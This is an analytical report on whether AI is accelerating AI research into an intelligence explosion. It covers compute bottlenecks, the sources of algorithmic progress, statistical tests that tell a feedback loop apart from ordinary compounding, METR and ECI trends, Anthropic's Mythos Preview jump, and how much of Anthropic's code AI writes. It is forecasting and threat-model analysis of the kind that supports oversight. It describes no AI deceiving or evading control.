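| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 25,000 | None |

Whenever σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, no matter how much labour the company adds.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson discusses an argument from Epoch AI based on this formula. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only five or six times faster. Epoch AI argued that a software-only acceleration would then fade before efficiency improved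 tenfold, but acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt at an estimate. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years in all.

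Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily use one in place of the other, they should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

log(research compute / staff) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant.

Here σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. At the estimated value of 2.58, labour can easily replace compute and research input has no ceiling.

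Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because experiments may have to grow along with frontier models to reveal anything about them. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a falling share of their money on wages, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with staff. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

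The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires experiments near the scale of the best models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know whether it does.

The data are also weak. Their only source for the split between research and training compute was a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. You's figures imply that nine times as much compute goes to experiments as to final runs, though the two sources may define research differently. Because the method uses only changes over time, an incorrect ratio matters only if the true ratio changed, which it may well have done as the companies grew.

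Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they left out 2024 or included only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, though 1 is within the margin of error.

The elasticity changes how high the returns to research, r, must be for software progress to accelerate on fixed chips:

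- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, doubling AI labour raises research input by only 41%, so r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, research input eventually approaches its ceiling and the acceleration ends, however high r is, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The middle case also depends on the weights. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill consider giving compute a weight of about two thirds. This would cut the returns to extra labour about threefold, to below 1. The returns would exceed 1 only if r were above 3, and the values in the previous section range from 0.8 to 2.1.

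More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training out of its model.

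### Whether better algorithms need bigger training runs

Computing power could also limit the loop if many improvements help little without large training runs. Pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to one estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions had produced that gain.

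They started with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same performance. They also compared it with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

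Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers was worth 352-fold. A better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training data added 3.7-fold, and all the other changes added 2.6-fold:

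352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of this total.

Some of what looks like steady invention may come from using a few old ideas on more and more chips. If a company trained ever larger models with the same modern algorithm, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to grow by about 63% a year, even though nobody had discovered anything. That growth would stop once the company's compute stopped growing.

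This is a problem for the estimates of r in the previous section, which rely on past growth in software efficiency. If bigger training runs produced part of that growth, r would be lower in a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson lowers his estimate of r partly for this reason.

However, a laboratory that stopped buying chips today could still have a very large supply, and a new algorithm as important as the transformer would help greatly at that scale. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues therefore give more reason to doubt that past rates of improvement would continue than to rule out another big advance. The researchers also extrapolated a long way from tiny models, ran no experiments on training data, and stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

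### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson considers a shortage of compute the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion, but he thinks estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the problem. They typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Substituting labour for capital also tends to be easier over long periods, because companies find new ways of working that suit the labour and capital they have. Fast AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

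These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't show that the elasticity in AI research is high. Davidson also describes several ways labour could replace compute, and there is at least some evidence about each.

AI could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. The number of experiments would then grow along with research labour, and research input would have no ceiling even if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought report that past algorithmic improvements made experiments and training runs more efficient. AI can also speed up the code directly, although AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, which was already in production, saved only 1% of training time.

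Reducing the compute each experiment needs doesn't help if experiments have to be near the size of the company's best models, since those models keep growing. Davidson replies that this argument wrongly implies that progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so that supply has been able to support fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues support his premise, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. But if larger runs made existing ideas more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, measured progress could have stayed steady even while researchers were short of large experiments.

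Researchers could also learn about large models by extrapolating from small ones. Many of the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at all the model sizes they tried, so experiments on small models would have been enough to judge them. Even the transformer's growing advantage was visible in models with under 30 million parameters when the team compared several sizes. Their reconstruction came within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

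But small experiments have also misled researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for how much larger a model and its training data should be when a developer has more compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule gave models too little data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models behind the original rule. In the reconstruction above, the better rule accounted for a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the old one. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Extrapolating from small experiments therefore seems to work well for small refinements but less reliably for the changes that matter most.

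Better judgement would also help, because AI researchers could choose more promising experiments and stop hopeless ones early. But if one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, even a researcher who always picked the right one would get only ten times as many improvements from the same chips. Anthropic's test of research judgement gave mixed evidence on whether today's models choose better than the company's researchers.

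Finally, Davidson mentions improvements that need few large experiments, such as better harnesses and data from the model's own use. He argues that only one of these routes has to work, since a company short of compute would switch to whichever needed the least. This is plausible, but a route that needs few experiments may also run out of improvements sooner.

Overall, Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. As the table shows, the two ends of that range give fairly similar results at first. With 100 times the labour, research input rises 6-fold if the elasticity is 0.83 and 10-fold if it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises 20-fold or 316-fold. He thinks limited compute probably wouldn't prevent an acceleration from starting, but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year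 without new hardware.

His range for the elasticity relies heavily on his view that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, which he formed by thinking about what abundant AI labour could do and talking to AI researchers. The CES formula is also an assumption. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* uses a different model, but its author can't yet measure the model's most important number. METR saw no evidence in 2026 of important limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR wasn't confident in that conclusion.

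### Slower loops through chips and electricity

A company that runs short of compute can also try to get more. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. Better designs get more computing from each chip, and better production makes more chips.

Both hardware loops are slower than the software one. A company can use a new training method in its next run, but a new chip design has to be tested, and the chips then have to be manufactured and installed. Making many more chips requires new factories and specialised machines for them. Data centres also need electricity, which can mean building power stations and connecting them to the grid.

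Amdahl's law applies to these delays too. Suppose a new chip takes a year to design and another year to manufacture and install. If AI could design it instantly, the cycle would shrink from two years to one. Any further speed-up would have to come from faster manufacturing and installation.

Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of such economic loops to that of the software loop. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates as long as the economy can supply the chips and data that AI revenue pays for. They roughly estimate the software loop at a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute a little over 0.4.

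They expect the economic loops to be slower, and both politics and engineering can delay them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investment could also become too large a share of the economy to keep growing at its recent rate.

These delays limit how sudden an acceleration could be, but they don't stop progress. Suppose a company had unlimited AI labour and an elasticity below 1. Once it reached the ceiling, its research input would grow at the same rate as its supply of chips. If that supply grew as fast as the world's, its research input would grow about 3.3-fold a year, similar to the growth in research effort behind today's progress.

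A sudden acceleration would therefore have to come mainly from better use of chips that companies already have. At an elasticity of 0.83, 100 times the AI labour would make research input six times as large without any new chips, and people outside the company might not notice until it released a model. An acceleration that depended on new hardware would probably take years, and outsiders could see the factories and power stations being built.

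## How to tell a feedback loop from ordinary compounding

A company's models would improve faster if AI sped up its research, but also if the company bought more chips, hired more people or found a better training method. Progress could look identical in all these cases for the first year or two.

### One curve, several explanations

Suppose an index like the ECI rises by 15 points in one year and 28.5 in the next. The second rise is 1.9 times the first, the ratio that METR estimated for Anthropic's models since October 2025, according to The Indian Express. At least three explanations fit:

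- The company had one exceptional year, perhaps because it trained an unusually large model, and progress will return to 15 points a year.
- Something raised the rate for good, such as a better training method or a fixed amount of help from AI, and next year will bring another 28.5 points.
- A feedback loop is running. Each year's better AI multiplies the rate by 1.9 again, so next year will bring about 54 points.

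Starting from an index of 100, they lead to these scores:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exceptional year | 115 | 143.5 | 158.5 | 173.5 |
| Lasting step | 115 | 143.5 | 172 | 200.5 |
| Loop that repeats the gain | 115 | 143.5 | 198 | 301 |

The first two years are the same in every row, so one year of faster growth can't tell us which explanation is right.

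A third year of data would help, but only a strong loop would stand out quickly. The 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so in this example the true rate in the second year could be between 22.5 and 42 points. A loop that multiplied the rate by 1.5 each year would bring 34 points in the third year, but a lasting step could easily do the same, because 34 is within that range.

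On an index like this, ordinary compounding looks like a straight line, and acceleration means that the number of points per year goes up.

Steady growth can also look like acceleration when someone adds several companies together. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so it grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither company has accelerated. (Anthropic also had an exceptional first quarter in 2026, so this explains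 only part of the real pattern.)

### Five tests

| Question | Evidence for a loop | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rate keep rising? | Each year's gain is larger than the last, for several years | The rate rises once, then levels off or falls back |
| Do outside inputs explain the rise? | Progress speeds up by more than chips, staff and spending can account for | Those inputs sped up by enough to explain it |
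| Do heavier users of AI gain more? | Teams and companies that rely most on AI speed up most, after they adopt it | Progress speeds up just as much where people use little AI, or before AI was useful |
| What happens without AI? | Research slows down when people work without it | Research continues at about the same speed |
| Who predicted it? | Forecasts that assumed a loop beat forecasts that assumed steady growth | Steady-growth forecasts do at least as well |

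Only a rate of progress that keeps rising while outside inputs stay constant would show that a loop can sustain itself. The other results could show that AI contributes to progress, or speeds it up, without showing that the speed-up causes further speed-up.

The figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much outside inputs explain. If a 1% increase in training compute adds 0.065 ECI points, then

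points per year from training compute = 6.5 × ln(yearly growth factor).

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which accounts for 9 to 10 points, or about two thirds, of a 15-point yearly rise. To raise the yearly gain from 15 points to 28.5 with compute alone, a company would need e^(13.5/6.5), or about 8 times, as much training compute as its usual growth would provide. Its compute would have to grow 36-fold in a year instead of 4.5-fold. An auditor with access to the company's records would almost certainly notice an increase that large.

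Whatever remains after this calculation may come from a very good idea people had that year rather than from AI. Conversely, AI may have caused some of the growth in inputs, if revenue from better models paid for the extra chips.

Heavy users of AI may progress faster than light users even without a feedback loop. Researchers tend to use AI most on work where a computer can check the answer, and reinforcement learning also works best there, so a feedback loop and a better training method would both produce the fastest progress in coding and mathematics. The best research teams may also be the first to adopt new tools. Checking when a speed-up began helps, because AI can't have caused one that started before it was useful for research.

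The cleanest test is to withhold AI at random. METR (2026) reports that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in early 2025, and that a later experiment pointed to a speed-up, but the developers and tasks likely to benefit most were often missing from it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR thinks comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Even a perfect experiment would measure the speed-up at only one moment, so detecting a loop would require repeating it with each new generation of models to see whether the benefit kept growing.

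### Start dates and tests that run out

The choice of start date can change an estimated growth rate several-fold. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. As a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, recounts, METR added that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had only six data points for that. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave more support to the faster rate. The result still depended heavily on where the line began:

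| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the fastest of these rates is probably a little too high.

Letting a computer choose the start date doesn't remove the problem. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted METR's data with two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, then repeated the fit many times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time. Half of the breakpoints fell between about February and May 2024, but 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, which would suggest a different cause. The method also assumes that the change happened at a single moment. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*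 points out that a real acceleration might be more gradual, as one caused by a feedback loop probably would be.

Tests also run out of difficult tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that when researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. The ECI avoids this problem, but its contents keep changing. It had nearly 40 benchmarks when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* announced it, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported adding seven more in July 2026 alone. When models score close to the maximum on most of the benchmarks, two strong models get similar scores and progress can seem to slow. Adding a harder benchmark can then reveal a gap that already existed.

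METR's test reached its limit in the same month that some people thought they saw a feedback loop starting. Globaia, a website that charts METR's results, puts the longest time horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

### Units and unreleased models

A time horizon can grow faster and faster without any feedback loop. Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake during each hour of a task. Its 50% horizon is then roughly

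0.69 / (chance of a fatal mistake per hour).

If that chance fell by one percentage point with each new model, from 4% to 3%, 2% and 1%, the horizon would go from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69. The next model would never make a fatal mistake, so its horizon would be infinite. Each model would improve by the same number of percentage points, and the acceleration would come entirely from measuring that improvement in hours.

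Todd says that many people expect something like this, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to work for several months. One of his readers disagreed, because a junior programmer who can complete a task of several weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years. If that expectation is right, shrinking doubling times on METR's test would be poor evidence that AI was speeding up research.

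The ECI avoids that problem, but its points have no fixed size either. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares them to IQ points and warns against treating the ECI and METR's time horizon as independent evidence. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shared flaw could have made both measures show an acceleration in 2024.

Public data also date models by their release, which can come months after training ends. If a company delayed one model and released the next one quickly, its progress would seem to stop and then jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump in April 2026 with no other change in the rate of progress. The public models alone would leave that explanation open. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated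 acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus had already tried to write down tests of this kind for the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether information technology was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, and tentatively concluded that it wasn't.

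The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution between information technology and the other inputs businesses use in production. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses use more and more cheap information technology, capital owners receive a growing share of income, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the inputs that computers can't replace eventually hold growth back, however good computers become.

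Nordhaus (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and tested six signs that it was coming, using US data:

| Sign | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 100 years away |
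| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | None |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity is surging in other industries because official figures miss improvements in technology | Negative | None |

The dates are less useful than the other results. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year once that share reached 80%, so he extended the trend in a straight line to 80% and got a date of roughly 2100. But if a singularity were coming, the share's rise would accelerate, and a straight line would put the date too late. Commenters in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that he had used fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology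 affects the economy.

His tests weren't designed to detect AI improving itself. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, technology in his simulation improves by a steady 10% a year, and growth accelerates only because cheap capital replaces labour. The tests could therefore have come out positive without any feedback loop in research. The negative results also can't rule out a loop inside a few AI companies, because the data ended around 2015 and such a loop could run for some time before it affected national productivity.

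Nordhaus did, however, say what he would measure and what result would count, so anyone can repeat his tests with newer data. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised the idea of a singularity, was less consistent. In 2001 he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil later suggested that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may well be true, but if he can add this explanation afterwards, no growth figure could have proved him wrong.

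The same analysis fits a standard statistical model to recent US growth and calculates the range in which 99% of quarters should fall through 2027. An annualised growth rate of 10% would be far outside that range and would need a special explanation, while a rate of 5% would not.

### The faster rate since 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The earlier rate is quite uncertain. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 with a confidence interval from 115 to 133, which is wider than a year's progress at the later rate.

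A feedback loop is an unlikely cause because AI wasn't yet doing much of the research. Even in January 2025, it wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

The leading alternative is the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) credits this approach with large gains in mathematics, science and coding, mostly without larger training runs.

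Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared this explanation with several others by testing eight curves on each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict the future poorly.

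One candidate was a single straight line. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The most dramatic was a hyperbola,

score = a + b / (t₀ − t),

which goes to infinity at the date t₀ and so represents a singularity.

The pair of lines did best overall on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the study couldn't establish the exact form of growth.

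The fourth measure, from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have trained their models less for these conditions. The lack of acceleration fits the reasoning-model explanation, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to see. The other measures did accelerate, and they cover mathematics and programming, which are also the subjects where reinforcement learning works best.

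The dates fit less well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about five months after the estimated break in the ECI. The LessWrong analysis of METR's data put the break at a similar time and found several non-reasoning models on the faster trend. One commenter pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which was so good at programming that people suspected Anthropic had already used more reinforcement learning to train it. If so, the change in training came before the long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI also says the division isn't clean, because companies started using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning steps within a few months of one another.

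### A steady rate up to GPT-6 Astra

A better training method could produce a lasting step, whereas a strong feedback loop should have made the rate rise again after 2024. On the public index, it didn't. These are some of the leading models of their day, with the average rate of improvement since the previous one:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
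| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 15 |

Anyone who started with o1 could claim that progress had been gradually accelerating, and anyone who started with GPT-4 Turbo could claim that it had slowed down. With errors of several points in many of the scores, neither claim would mean much. The simplest description is a rise in 2024 followed by about 15 points a year. (Astra's score comes from a later edition of the index, which puts Gemini 3 Pro about half a point lower.)

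During the same period, AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic. If AI had made research across the industry several times faster, the best public scores should have started to rise more quickly. They hadn't by September 2026, which is good evidence against a speed-up of that size.

A steady rate of progress is weaker evidence against a small feedback loop than against a large one. If ideas were getting harder to find, or the gains from reasoning models were starting to run out, progress might have slowed without AI's help. A small feedback loop could then have kept the rate at 15 points. Ruling this out would also require knowing precisely how fast training compute grew, which outsiders can only estimate.

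Progress in Anthropic's public models may have sped up a little more than progress in the industry as a whole. The models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then about 18 a year up to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. That would be a 1.4-fold acceleration, but it depends almost entirely on the score for Opus 4.5, which has a confidence interval of 147 to 153. Anthropic's rate didn't change if the true score was at the top of that range, and it roughly doubled if the score was at the bottom.

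### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

The argument about a possible loop became more serious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the published chart that the model scored about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 153 two months earlier. At the previous rate, an 8-point gain would have taken roughly six months.

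Anthropic calculated the acceleration in two ways. When it started the faster trend at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold increase. When it started the trend one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a 4.28-fold increase. The larger figure mostly reflects the gap between two models. Forecasting AI Futures calculated that if time horizons sped up by the same factors, their doubling time would fall from three months to about 1.6 months in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so starting the trend one model later would more than double the predicted growth rate.

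Todd considered four possible causes:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind on the ECI.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, and these would continue to produce faster progress on such tests.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun.

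He thought the first two most likely, though he couldn't rule out the others.

The second cause could be large enough to explain the jump, judging by the relationship between compute and ECI. The usual trend would have added about 2.5 points in two months, which leaves 5.5 points to explain. By the same formula as before, training a model with e^(5.5/6.5), or 2.3 times, the expected compute would add those points. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. The formula comes from Epoch AI's public index and may not apply exactly to Anthropic's, but it suggests that one large training run could have produced the whole jump.

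Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, also fits this explanation, because it was back on the old trend. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview was the first of a new, larger class of models, so the Opus models seem to have kept improving at their usual rate while Anthropic added a larger one. Nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with Opus 4.7, though Anthropic had probably been using it internally for somewhat longer.

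There is also evidence that Anthropic was catching up. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found Mythos Preview close to the industry's trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data and Naam had only rescaled it. The results are compatible if Anthropic had been behind its competitors, because it could then make a large jump without moving the frontier any faster than usual. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 was 4 points below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index.

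Anthropic said that AI wasn't the cause. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that its models hadn't helped them significantly. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were secret. Todd estimated that AI had made overall progress at Anthropic only about 1.2 times as fast, which was far too little to explain six months of gains in two months.

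The jump now looks less like a fluke, because Anthropic's faster rate had lasted about a year by November, when METR published its assessment. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the faster rate, although one unusually large run could still explain much of the gain from Mythos Preview. People who expected progress to fall back to the old rate seem to have been wrong about Anthropic, even if they were right about what caused the jump in April. But a year of faster progress fits a single, lasting increase in the rate as well as it fits a feedback loop.

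### Who predicted what happened

Todd listed several signs that, if seen in the following months, would make a feedback loop more likely, including more models above the ECI trend, Anthropic's revenue continuing to grow at its faster rate, and rising prices for computing power. The price of renting AI chips had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. If AI labour became much more valuable while the supply of chips stayed limited, prices should keep rising. But a popular new coding product would also raise prices, so he was right to treat this as only one sign among several.

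His suggestion that Mythos Preview could have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours was impossible to check properly because METR's longest task took 30 hours.

Forecasts about Anthropic mostly turned out too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz calculates that progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly. This counts in favour of people who took a feedback loop seriously, although progress can speed up for other reasons.

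For the industry's public models, a straight-line forecast was hard to improve on. Adding 15 points a year to Gemini 3 Pro's November 2025 score of 154 gives 166 for September 2026, exactly what GPT-6 Astra scored. The same line gives 181 for September 2027. If every leading company instead improved at 28.5 points a year, the best model would reach about 194 by then.

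## How much AI speeds up AI researchers

Capability indexes show how fast models improve, but not how much of the improvement came from AI. Another approach is to start with the people who build the models and ask how much more they achieve with AI than without it. AI companies have published some very large numbers about this, but those numbers describe different things. It helps to keep four quantities apart:

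- code written, usually counted in lines
- tasks finished, such as bugs fixed or experiments run
- research results, meaning findings that help to build a better model
- capability progress, the rate at which models improve

AI usually increases the amount of code researchers produce by more than it speeds up progress in AI capabilities. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job. Some of the extra tasks researchers complete with AI are ones nobody would have bothered with before. Capability progress also depends on computing power, not just research results.

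Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a similar loss in ordinary software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gain to users may have been even smaller.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's figure of over 80% for May 2026 is the share of merged lines of code that it can attribute to Claude. Merged code has become part of the company's shared codebase, so the figure leaves out throwaway scripts and much experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when that code is included. The company considers the lower figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

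The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Suppose an engineer types as much as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs. Claude's share is 80%, and the engineer produces five times as much code. Now suppose instead that the total stays the same and the engineer spends the time saved on checking Claude's work. Claude's share is still 80%, but the work gets done no faster. In an earlier post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

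Anthropic's other well-known figure is that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also describes the figure as the output of a "typical engineer", but Thomas Kwa of METR points out that it is a mean, so a few very heavy users of Claude could account for much of the rise.

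If engineers now produce eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer used to produce in total. Engineers probably aren't writing more code by hand than they did in 2024, and one told Anthropic that they had written none for about five months. Much of that 20% is presumably unrecorded work by Claude or the output of other tools.

Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of its employees' coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections.

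A task done by AI can be worth much less than the time a person would have needed to do it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic itself says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes were useful but didn't save the company four years of an engineer's time.

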